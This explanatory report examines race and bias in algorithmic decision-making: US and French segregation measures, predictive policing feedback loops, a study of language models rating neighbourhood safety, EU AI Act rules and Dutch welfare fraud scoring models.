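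However, the rule does not measure segregation by origin or discrimination, and researchers have found both. In 2003 the sociologist Georges Felouzis published a study of about 144,000 pupils at lower secondary schools in the Bordeaux region. School files did not record origin, so he used first names as a proxy. One tenth of the schools taught 40 percent of the pupils whose names suggested North African, sub-Saharan or Turkish origin. First names misclassify some children, but such errors would tend to make the concentration look weaker than it is.

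In a test that the French labour ministry published in 2021, researchers sent about 9,600 fictitious applications to employers. Applicants with North African names were almost a third less likely to hear back than equally qualified applicants with French names. This is strong evidence of discrimination, because only the names and other invented details differed. A policy that targets poor neighbourhoods cannot solve this problem. A graduate of Algerian descent who earns enough to leave a priority neighbourhood loses the policy's support but can still face discrimination from the same employers.

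### The American screening tool

In the United States, President Biden's Justice40 initiative directed 40 percent of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. To identify them, the White House Council on Environmental Quality released a map called the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool in February 2022. The tool left out race, as does California's CalEnviroScreen, according to Legal Planet's *Justice 40 and Identifying Disadvantaged Communities* (2022).

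White House officials acknowledged that race was a major factor in who suffers from environmental hazards. They left it out of their climate justice screening tool because they expected fewer legal challenges without it, Costley (2022) reported in *Race excluded as WH rolls out climate justice screening tool*. The census had already collected the data, so the decision concerned only the model. Later versions displayed each tract's racial make-up but did not use it in the method, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Frequently asked questions*.

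According to the Greenlining Institute, a Californian policy organisation, a tract typically qualified if its share of people on low incomes was above the 65th percentile nationally and it was in the worst tenth for at least one environmental or health burden. The final version of November 2022 had 30 such criteria and added land within the boundaries of federally recognised tribes.

*Justice40 Initiative*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, examined whom this race-free rule selected. Black, Hispanic and Native American people were 30 percent of the US population but 49 percent of the population of qualifying tracts. Since 34 percent of all Americans lived in such tracts, about 56 percent of people in these groups did, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. Income and pollution were good enough proxies for race that the tool favoured these groups without using racial data.

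Critics argued that this was not enough. The Center for Neighborhood Technology found that people of colour made up 64 percent of residents in the tracts selected by the first version, but only 37 percent in the tracts that a later version added. This was below their national share of 40 percent, so the expansion diluted the focus on them. iNFOnews reported on a study that found gaps in exposure to air pollution might not shrink, and might even grow, if the government used the tool to distribute the money.

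Part of the explanation may be that the tool gave only a yes or a no, so a tract with one serious burden counted the same as a tract with ten. According to Rhodium Group, Black, Hispanic and Native American people made up 60 percent of residents in tracts that exceeded at least five of the criteria and 71 percent in tracts that exceeded at least ten. A government could therefore have directed more money to these groups without using race by ranking tracts on the number of burdens. Ranking would not help with burdens that nobody measures. If agencies have placed fewer air monitors in Black districts, for instance, the count will miss some of the pollution there.

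The tool went offline one day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *‘Canary in a Coal Mine’*. A coalition of data specialists posted an unofficial copy in under three days, as some of its members recount in Wilkins-Steinrueck, Nost and Gehrke's *Trump Removes Access to CEJST, Our New Coalition Restores It*. The administration also dismantled Justice40, so the copy does not guide the programme the council built the tool for.

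Environmental and science groups sued in April 2025 over the removal of this tool and others, including EJScreen, an environmental agency's map that did contain demographic indicators (Mondaq, *Environmental and Science Advocacy Groups Sue EPA and Other Agencies*). In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because the groups had not shown that the removal harmed them, so the judge did not need to decide whether deleting the maps was lawful (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Lawsuit Over Deleted Climate Mapping Tools Tossed*, 2026). Leaving race out may have protected the screening tool in court, but the tool was still removed after the government changed.

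### Groups learned from segregation

Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma for designers of such systems. A model that ignores race reproduces the racial inequality of the society it learns from. Using race, even to correct unfair results, relies on categories that governments created to rank people and helps preserve them. The invented risk score illustrates the first problem, and the Danish "non-Western" category illustrates the second.

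They propose to let a program find the groups instead. For each person it would take features linked to how others assign race, such as appearance, class and national origin. It would then look for the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods. In a simplified, invented city with three areas of equal size, the shares of residents with each feature are:

| Area | Low income | Parent born abroad | Left-handed |
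|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Centre | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| South | 50% | 70% | 10% |

From one area to the next, the share of residents with a low income rises by 20 points, the share with a parent born abroad rises by 30, and the third share does not change. Principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding such combinations, would therefore weight the features in the ratio 2 : 3 : 0. A resident with a low income scores 2, one with a parent born abroad scores 3, and one with both scores 5. People who score above a cut-off form a group, and a designer can then check whether other models treat that group fairly and correct any that do not.

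The approach is attractive because its groups follow actual segregation in a particular city and change when it changes. Left-handedness does not define a group because it has nothing to do with where people live. The program might also find a segregated group that no official category covers. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system, and they acknowledge that its groups might not match the racial categories through which people experience discrimination.

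The example also shows that the designer still has a good deal of power. With a cut-off of 3, the group contains everyone with a parent born abroad, which is close to the old Dutch definition of *allochtoon*. With a cut-off of 4, it contains only those who are also poor. Someone must also choose the features, and a database of skin colours taken from photographs could be more dangerous than the census category it replaces.

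Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem but reject this solution. They argue that race has power even though people constructed it, so replacing it with similar categories for measurement avoids the issue. They also doubt that groups derived from housing segregation would suit the study of courts, schools or employers, where race works in other ways. People would, in their view, treat the new groups as races anyway, as customers of DNA-testing companies treat genetic ancestry as race despite scientists' warnings.

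The first objection is the most convincing. An employer who discards an application because of a surname reacts to what the name suggests to him, not to a combination of features that varies between neighbourhoods. Benthall and Haynes also partly concede the point, since they suggest testing their method by comparing its groups with people's recorded race. Somebody would therefore have to collect racial labels at least once to find out whether the program works without them.

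Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories but choose the measure to fit the question. How strangers see a person matters most for studying discrimination, while how people describe themselves suits research on voting. They recommend collecting several measures where possible. That is realistic in a survey, but a benefits office can hardly ask all claimants how strangers perceive their race. Benthall and Haynes propose the easier step of attaching a note to every racial label in a dataset, recording who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. With such notes, ProPublica would have known how the racial labels in the Broward County records were assigned.

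### What EU law allows in 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as a person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest defined in law. The AI Act of 2024 added a permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. It covered only providers, the organisations that develop a system, and only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in welfare, employment and policing. A city that bought such a system could not rely on this permission to test it.

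That changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which deleted the old provision, Article 10(5), and inserted a new Article 4a. The permission now extends to deployers, meaning organisations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The lawmakers' reasoning mentions risk scores for permit applications, which can keep some groups from public services. Article 4a is already in force. An organisation may use the data only where strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

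- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonyms protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
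- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The European Commission proposed relaxing the "strictly necessary" standard. EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the words to be kept (National Law Review), and the final agreement restored the standard (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on it only in October 2026 (Rudl 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*).

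Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them of deployers, or of providers of systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must check for bias, but DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that this duty will apply to uses such as welfare and policing only from 2 December 2027. For older systems meant for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030. Until then, a city can usually choose not to check whether its risk score burdens a minority.

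The permission is useful to a Dutch city that does want to know, because the population register already records where residents' parents were born. A French agency could rely on the same article but would have no such records. It would have to ask claimants, within the limits of French law, or guess from their names. The Danish list of parallel societies probably falls outside the AI Act altogether, because people set its thresholds rather than a program deriving them from data.

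The duty to delete the data guards against misuse, but it makes repeated checks harder. A risk score that learns from its own results can become biased again after an update, and the city would then need to obtain the data a second time. The ban on access by other parties may also stop a city from sharing the data with independent researchers, who have more reason than the city to look for faults.

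## Predicting crime by place

Police forces give risk scores to places as well as to people. In place-based predictive policing, a force uses records of past crime to estimate where crime is most likely to happen next, and sends patrols there. The data need not include ethnic categories. Critics worry mainly about feedback loops, because the records depend partly on where officers patrolled before.

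### From crime reports to patrols

Place-based prediction software divides a city into a grid of small cells. PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011, used squares of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. A model uses the type, place and time of recorded incidents to predict the crime rate in each cell, and the program ranks the cells by that rate. At the start of a shift, officers receive a map of the highest-ranked cells and visit them when they have time. The force hopes their presence will deter offenders.

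Before predictive software, police already concentrated patrols where records showed many crimes, a practice called hot spots policing, but analysts mapped those places with simple statistics. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that newer software handles more data and works much faster, but that there are too few studies to settle whether it reduces crime.

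PredPol's makers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the assumption that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula, which in simplified notation is

expected rate = μ + sum over past incidents of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here μ is the cell's usual rate, θ is the number of further crimes that an incident triggers on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an invented cell has μ = 0.02 crimes a day, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. Unreported burglaries add nothing, but a reported one from yesterday adds 0.018 and one from ten days ago adds 0.007, so the expected rate is 0.045, more than twice the usual one.

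Other systems score named people. Chicago's police had a Strategic Subject List of people at risk of committing or suffering gun violence. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, cites a newspaper's finding that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people on a similar list, at least one in ten of whom were minors. The Dutch police also scored people's risk of becoming violent. Until mid-2017, people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background consistently scored higher, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*.

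Everyone who lives in or walks through a high-ranking cell may meet more police, even though a place-based system does not put individuals on a list.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two areas, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police used to patrol North more, so their records show 60 incidents there and 40 in South. The force has ten officers, and each discovers ten incidents a month, whichever area they patrol. The table compares two ways of using the records.

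| | Patrols in proportion to the records | All patrols to the area with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | North 60, South 40 (60% in North) | North 60, South 40 (60% in North) |
| After 1 month | North 120, South 80 (60%) | North 160, South 40 (80%) |
| After 2 months | North 180, South 120 (60%) | North 260, South 40 (87%) |
| After 10 months | North 660, South 440 (60%) | North 1,060, South 40 (96%) |

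If police assign patrols in proportion to predicted crime, six officers find 60 incidents in North and four find 40 in South. Each month's results seem to confirm the prediction, so the split never corrects itself. If police send all patrols to North, nobody looks for crime in South, and the gap in recorded crime grows.

Ensign and colleagues added chance to this picture. In their model, an officer goes to one of two areas each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of the records, and may or may not find a crime there. They proved that if the areas have equal crime, the long-run split depends on the starting records and luck. From a start of 60 and 40, North's share will usually settle between 50 and 70 percent. If crime differs even slightly, such as a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and 11 percent in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to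 the area with more crime. It then identifies the higher-crime area correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents of North and South each report 50 incidents a month, the first month adds 110 records for North and 90 for South. North's share falls to 57 percent and keeps moving towards 50. But when the two areas have different amounts of crime, residents' reports only limit the error. If North has 60 percent of the crime, and residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives North about 65 percent of the patrols.

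Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding part of what officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol an area. North gets 60 percent of the patrols, so the force drops 60 percent of the 60 incidents found there and keeps 24. It drops 40 percent of the 40 found in South and also keeps 24. In simulations with PredPol's model, this brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise. The remedy assumes that officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not.

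### What the software did in American cities

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the first widely cited demonstration of the feedback loop in 2016. Lum summarises it in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), on the site of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and used a national health survey and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across many neighbourhoods, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. When the simulated patrols found extra crime there, it recommended those places even more.

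Critics of Lum and Isaac's simulation objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. About 65 percent of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. The reply is sound as far as the mechanism is concerned, since it would work wherever drug use actually occurred. But officers have unusually wide choice about where to look for drugs, so the simulation does not show how biased a forecast of burglaries would be.

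Evidence about real predictions came five years later, after PredPol left its customers' files on an unsecured server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. In 32 of them, the most-targeted 5 percent of small census areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. PredPol answered that its software had no data on residents, and that some areas got more patrol boxes because people there reported more crime.

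The Markup's figures show whose neighbourhoods the software picked, but not whether it picked them too often, because nobody knows the true amount of crime in each area. The effect on residents is also uncertain. In the 11 jurisdictions that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. In Los Angeles, logs showed that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations.

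The accuracy of the predictions is easier to test where police ignored them, since patrols there cannot have deterred the predicted crimes. Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but hardly ever used it to direct officers. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the software's predictions for most of 2018 with crimes that people later reported. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6 percent matched a reported crime, as did 0.1 percent of 10,141 burglary predictions. These percentages make the software look worse than it is, because burglary is rare and a forecast for one block and one shift will usually fail. Even so, all the burglary forecasts together anticipated only 8 of the 116 reported burglaries. Plainfield is one small city, but the result makes it harder to argue that the software is accurate enough to justify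 some unfairness.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles was more favourable. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether the algorithm's map or a human analyst's was used, and the officers did not know which they had. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

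The random draw makes this good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not make arrests more biased in the short run. PredPol's founders took part in the study, but the design leaves little room for their interest to affect the result. The trial did not test whether the analysts' maps were fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say it cannot show whether arrests are systematically biased. The trial also did not count stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Because algorithm and analyst alternated at random for less than a year, a slow feedback loop would have been hard to detect.

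*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 days of policing in Baltimore, with patrols following either predictive software or ordinary hot spots policing. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the longer run. In some settings the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. A city that goes back from the software to hot spots maps can therefore still develop feedback loops, and it cannot assume from Oakland's example which residents will be over-policed.

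### Victims' reports and officers' discoveries

Much of the disagreement is about which crime data the model should use. Police usually record a burglary because a victim calls, but they mostly record drug possession because an officer stops and searches someone. The Los Angeles trial used burglary, car theft and theft from cars. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company advised customers to leave out drug offences and others that depend on officers' discretion. Some customers predicted drug crime anyway.

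Leaving out crimes that officers discover removes the most direct source of the feedback loop, but victims do not all report crime equally. Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which another team simulated crimes in Bogotá and kept only a share of them, based on how often victims in each district report crime. The model then marked fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever their true crime rate, so residents who report less because they distrust the police may get less protection. In the United States, a 2019 government report found that only 41 percent of victims of violence told the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. A model based on victims' reports there may therefore overstate crime in Black and Hispanic areas compared with white ones.

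More patrols can also protect residents. A study involving one of PredPol's founders calculated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would have reduced protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims. This argument is serious if patrols prevent burglaries there, but much weaker if the extra officers mostly search young men. A crime forecast cannot predict which of the two will happen.

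### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System in-house and tried it in Amsterdam before taking it nationwide in 2017. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square it counted recent nearby incidents of a given type and known suspects of such crimes living nearby. A regression then estimated the chance of another incident soon. In 2022, 160 teams used it for home burglary and 71 for nuisance by young people.

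Sources disagree on whether the model used the share of "non-Western" residents. Vice (2020) lists the "number of non-Western immigrants" among the variables the system had used, along with single-parent households and people on benefits. In 2017 the developer told a Dutch newspaper that ethnicity was not a factor because it was a "politically incorrect variable" (DutchNews, *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings*, 2017). In 2022 the justice minister told parliament that the police had until recently received the percentage of "non-Western" residents from Statistics Netherlands, but had not used it as an input and now blocked it on arrival (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, 2022). These accounts would be consistent if an early version used the variable and a later one did not, though the minister did not say so.

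The police received the category as part of a ready-made dataset. Van Schie argues that Dutch agencies choose categories partly because they are available, cheap and familiar. After the category was removed, the system continued until the end of 2022 to use neighbourhood figures on income, age and household type, which can act as proxies for origin.

To avoid a feedback loop in which extra patrols produce extra data, the police relied mainly on reports from the public and left out most of what officers observed themselves. In 2022 they were still checking whether the two kinds of record had become mixed. The minister also conceded that the public's reports could contain bias. That risk is probably greater for nuisance by young people than for burglary, since a neighbour who calls the police about teenagers on a bench is partly judging the teenagers.

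The police stopped using the system on 1 December 2025, which became widely known when the newspaper *NRC* reported it in February 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the new justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament that the system had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met the police's standards for algorithms, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He added that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, although Amnesty International had warned of the risk. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no discrimination occurred, because residents who meet a patrol cannot know whether it is there because of the system's map.

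### How language models rate neighbourhoods

People also ask chat assistants where it is safe to walk or rent. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, August 2026) had seven language models rate the safety of walking alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4. Each prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both.

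Six models gave nearly the same rating everywhere when they had only an area's coordinates. When the area's name was added, every model's ratings varied and were generally lower where police had recorded more violent crime, so the names carried some real information. For one model, however, the link with crime in Los Angeles was too weak to distinguish from chance. Adding the name also lowered ratings more in areas with more Black residents in Chicago and in areas with more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

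In Chicago, the Black share of an area and its crime rate are too closely correlated (0.75) to tell whether the models' safety ratings differ by race more than crime would justify. Nguyen and Lin could test this in Los Angeles, where they formed 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar rates of violent crime, one at least half Hispanic and the other at most a quarter. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood less safe, by 0.18 to 2.30 points on average. A separate regression that also held income constant implies that GPT-4o-mini would rate a neighbourhood with 78 percent Hispanic residents 1.14 points lower than one with 11 percent and the same crime and income. Other differences between neighbourhoods, such as street lighting or empty shops, could explain part of the gap.

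Nguyen and Lin also tested GPT-4o-mini with names placed in the wrong city, such as Chicago's Englewood described as a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. The ratings barely changed, which suggests that the model was responding to the name's reputation. Adding the neighbourhood's crime rank within the city to the prompt did not remove the gap. Hiding the name would remove the stereotype, but also most of the useful information. The gap tended to be larger in models with better knowledge of a city's neighbourhoods, so more capable models may not solve the problem, although seven models are too few to be sure.

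These comparisons measure the ratings against recorded crime, which has the faults already described. If police over-record crime in Hispanic areas, the models underrate these areas even more than it appears, because some of the crime that seems to justify low ratings would not be real. If victims there report less, part of the apparent stereotype could reflect crime missing from the records. Nguyen and Lin therefore compared homicide, which police nearly always learn about, with offences such as trespass and drug possession, whose recorded numbers depend on where officers look. The low ratings tracked homicide but not these offences, so it is unlikely that the models simply reproduced patrol patterns. The check is limited, since the two kinds of crime are hard to separate in Chicago and the Los Angeles data omit drug and vice offences. Homicide counts may also be biased, and they are a poor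 guide to the risk for a passer-by.

### What the AI Act bans and where police still use predictions

Van Weel explains that the EU's AI Act bans police from using a system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality traits. This ban does not cover systems that combine such an assessment with other evidence, such as facts linking the person to a crime. He adds that systems meant to predict offences or reoffending are classed as high-risk and face strict rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

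The ban applies to assessments of individual people, so it does not prohibit predicting crime by map square. Place-based systems probably do not count as high-risk either, because the Act's list refers to the risk of a natural person offending. However, they can also use data about individuals. The Dutch system raised a square's score when known suspects lived nearby, which affected how closely police watched the suspects' neighbours. Ordinary law still applies to such systems, and van Weel says Dutch police may not use one that causes direct or indirect discrimination.

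The Act does not govern police in the United States or Britain. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had already stopped using PredPol, and one police chief called it "a useless tool". But place-based prediction continues. Police in Baltimore began using such tools around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the city had not first studied how they would work there. In Britain, police in Kent tested predictive patrols in the 2010s, and in August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI-based crime map of England and Wales, which it wants to have working by 2030.

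## Scoring welfare recipients for fraud

A welfare agency can score individuals, rather than areas as police forecasts do, because claimants must tell it about their income, home and family. Most people investigated have done nothing wrong, so the main dispute is about how the scores distribute needless investigations among groups.

### From old files to a list of names

A program learns to score welfare recipients for risk from cases that investigators have already checked and labelled "error found" or "no error found". The city can then investigate everyone above a set score, as Amsterdam did, or a set share of claimants with the highest scores, as Rotterdam did. A set score that is slightly too low can produce far more investigations than planned, while a set share keeps the number of investigations the same even if fraud halves.

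The model learns to predict a label that covers more than fraud. In Rotterdam, people on welfare must report every change in their finances or living situation, so a file with an "error" may belong to someone who hid a second income or to someone who forgot to mention a new flatmate.

### False positive rates

The false positive rate is the share of people with correct files whom the model flags anyway:

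false positive rate = wrongly flagged ÷ (wrongly flagged + rightly left alone)

In an invented city, groups A and B have the same number of members and the same number of errors, but the model flags twice as many people in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, with an error | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged, without an error | 240 | 90 |
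| False positive rate | 240 ÷ 900 = 26.7% | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |

Among recipients with correct files, those in group A are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation as those in group B. The 150 extra investigations in group A find no errors, so the city gains nothing from them.

The choice is harder when the groups differ in how often their files contain errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 files in group C and 100 of 1,000 in group D have errors. The model flags 60 percent of the files with errors in both groups, and half of the people it flags in each group have an error. It therefore flags 240 people in C, 120 of them wrongly, and 120 in D, 60 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 120 ÷ 800 = 15 percent in C and 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7 percent in D.

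Two of the measures are equal for both groups, but the false positive rate is higher for group C. The city could raise the cut-off for C until the false positive rates match, but it would then miss more errors there than in D. As long as the groups have different error rates and the model makes mistakes, no cut-offs can make all three measures equal.

### SyRI and the problem districts

A Dutch law in force from 2014 let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service ask the social affairs ministry to combine their files and report people who looked suspicious, using a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes as much of the method as the government had disclosed.

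The government's examples of indicators included two people registered at different addresses who seemed to live together, and a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. Each indicator earned points, with more points for rarer ones, and a person whose total fell below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. Labour inspectorate staff then checked the hits by hand. The ministry could keep a risk report on someone for up to two years, and that person would learn of it only by asking or if an investigation followed.

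Inspection teams used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014. Of the 21 they completed, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods. Later projects covered Bloemhof, Hillesluis and the Afrikaander neighbourhood in Rotterdam, and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The minister had argued that such projects would improve living conditions there and offer help to people who avoided care.

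Looking for fraud only in poor districts can start a feedback loop like those in policing, because all the errors the government finds will come from those districts.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and declared it not binding. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing aim but held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. Officials could use 17 categories of data, so broad that the court found it "hard to imagine" any personal data they left out, and no independent body checked in advance whether a project needed the data. The government also kept the indicators and the model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. As a result, neither the residents nor the court could verify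 how the system worked.

Civil rights groups, two private citizens and a trade union federation had also argued that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatised poor districts. The court found a risk that the system would create links based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, but did not find that it discriminated. It held that while the model stayed secret, nobody could tell whether the safeguards prevented such links. It also said that using risk profiles does not in itself breach Article 8. The ruling therefore left room for a municipality to score its residents with a model that outsiders could check.

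Many municipalities already had their own tools, including a national "fraud scorecard" that rated applicants on features such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. The national version ended in 2020, but some municipalities kept using software with identical scoring, according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

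Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. In an average year, it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published an investigation based on the model itself, which the city had handed over after months of negotiation. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe their tests of the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city had refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file with the charts turned out to contain the underlying records, without names or addresses.

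The model had 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, days spent in financial difficulty, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language, and one of these had codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, which the city could not explain, and they were over-represented among the high scores.

The model scored each person using 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. Each tree corrected mistakes left by the trees before it, and the model combined the 500 numbers into one score.

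The training files were a poor sample of the city's recipients. Some came from random checks, but others came from anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the training files were labelled as showing wrongdoing, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. In a representative sample, about 880 of the files would have been for people under 27, but only 52 were. Age was still by far the most important variable, with younger people receiving higher scores, so the model's strongest pattern was based partly on very few examples.

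The journalists tested the model by changing one attribute at a time. To measure the effect of gender, for instance, they made two copies of all the records, set every person's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and ran the model on both. Any difference in the scores came from gender alone. They counted a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top tenth of the original records.

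| Change made to every record | Result |
|---|---|
| Good Dutch to poor Dutch, on all language variables | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Passed the Dutch language requirement 720 days ago to not passed | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Man to woman | 1.25 times as likely |
| Older to younger | Average score up from 0.45 to 0.56 |

Comparing real men and women would have understated the effect of gender. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02, because men's other attributes partly offset the difference. For parents, comparing real files would have overstated the effect. Parents were over-represented in the top tenth of scores by a factor of 1.7, but giving everyone one child in the data produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from features associated with parenthood,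 such as having been in a relationship.

Changing several attributes at once had a larger effect. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother with poor Dutch and money problems, the records were more than five times as likely to be flagged as when they described a single Dutch man. Language was an imperfect proxy for origin, and speakers of Turkish were under-represented among the high scores. Even so, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high-risk by language.

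The test shows which attributes raised a score, but not whether the model was wrong about the people it flagged more often. The city did not tell the journalists which files contained errors, so they could not calculate false positive rates. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may really have had more errors. This leaves the size of the bias uncertain, but it does little to defend the model, which Rotterdam's own evaluation found only 50 percent better than picking people at random. If random checks find problems in 21 of every 100 files, checks based on the model would find them in about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated needlessly.

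The model's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. Other checks found bias, which remained after officials changed the variables four times. According to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, the city suspended the model in 2021 after external auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. The city had stopped using the model more than a year before the 2023 investigation that some later accounts credit with ending it.

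In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have found the model's biases before using it by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. That is plausible for the language variables and the comments on appearance, which would have looked suspect on inspection, but less so for an effect like that of gender, which other variables partly concealed and only a test could measure.

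### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national childcare benefits scandal became public. The government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from three news organisations, describes how the city tried to do better.

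Smart Check scored new welfare applications. Before that, caseworkers decided which ones to send to the investigations department, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would pick fewer people and be right more often. The city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

The safeguards went well beyond Rotterdam's. The model had only 15 variables, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which could act as proxies. The city chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so staff could see what had raised a score. Under the procedure in *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed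 investigating, a second would investigate and a third would decide. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

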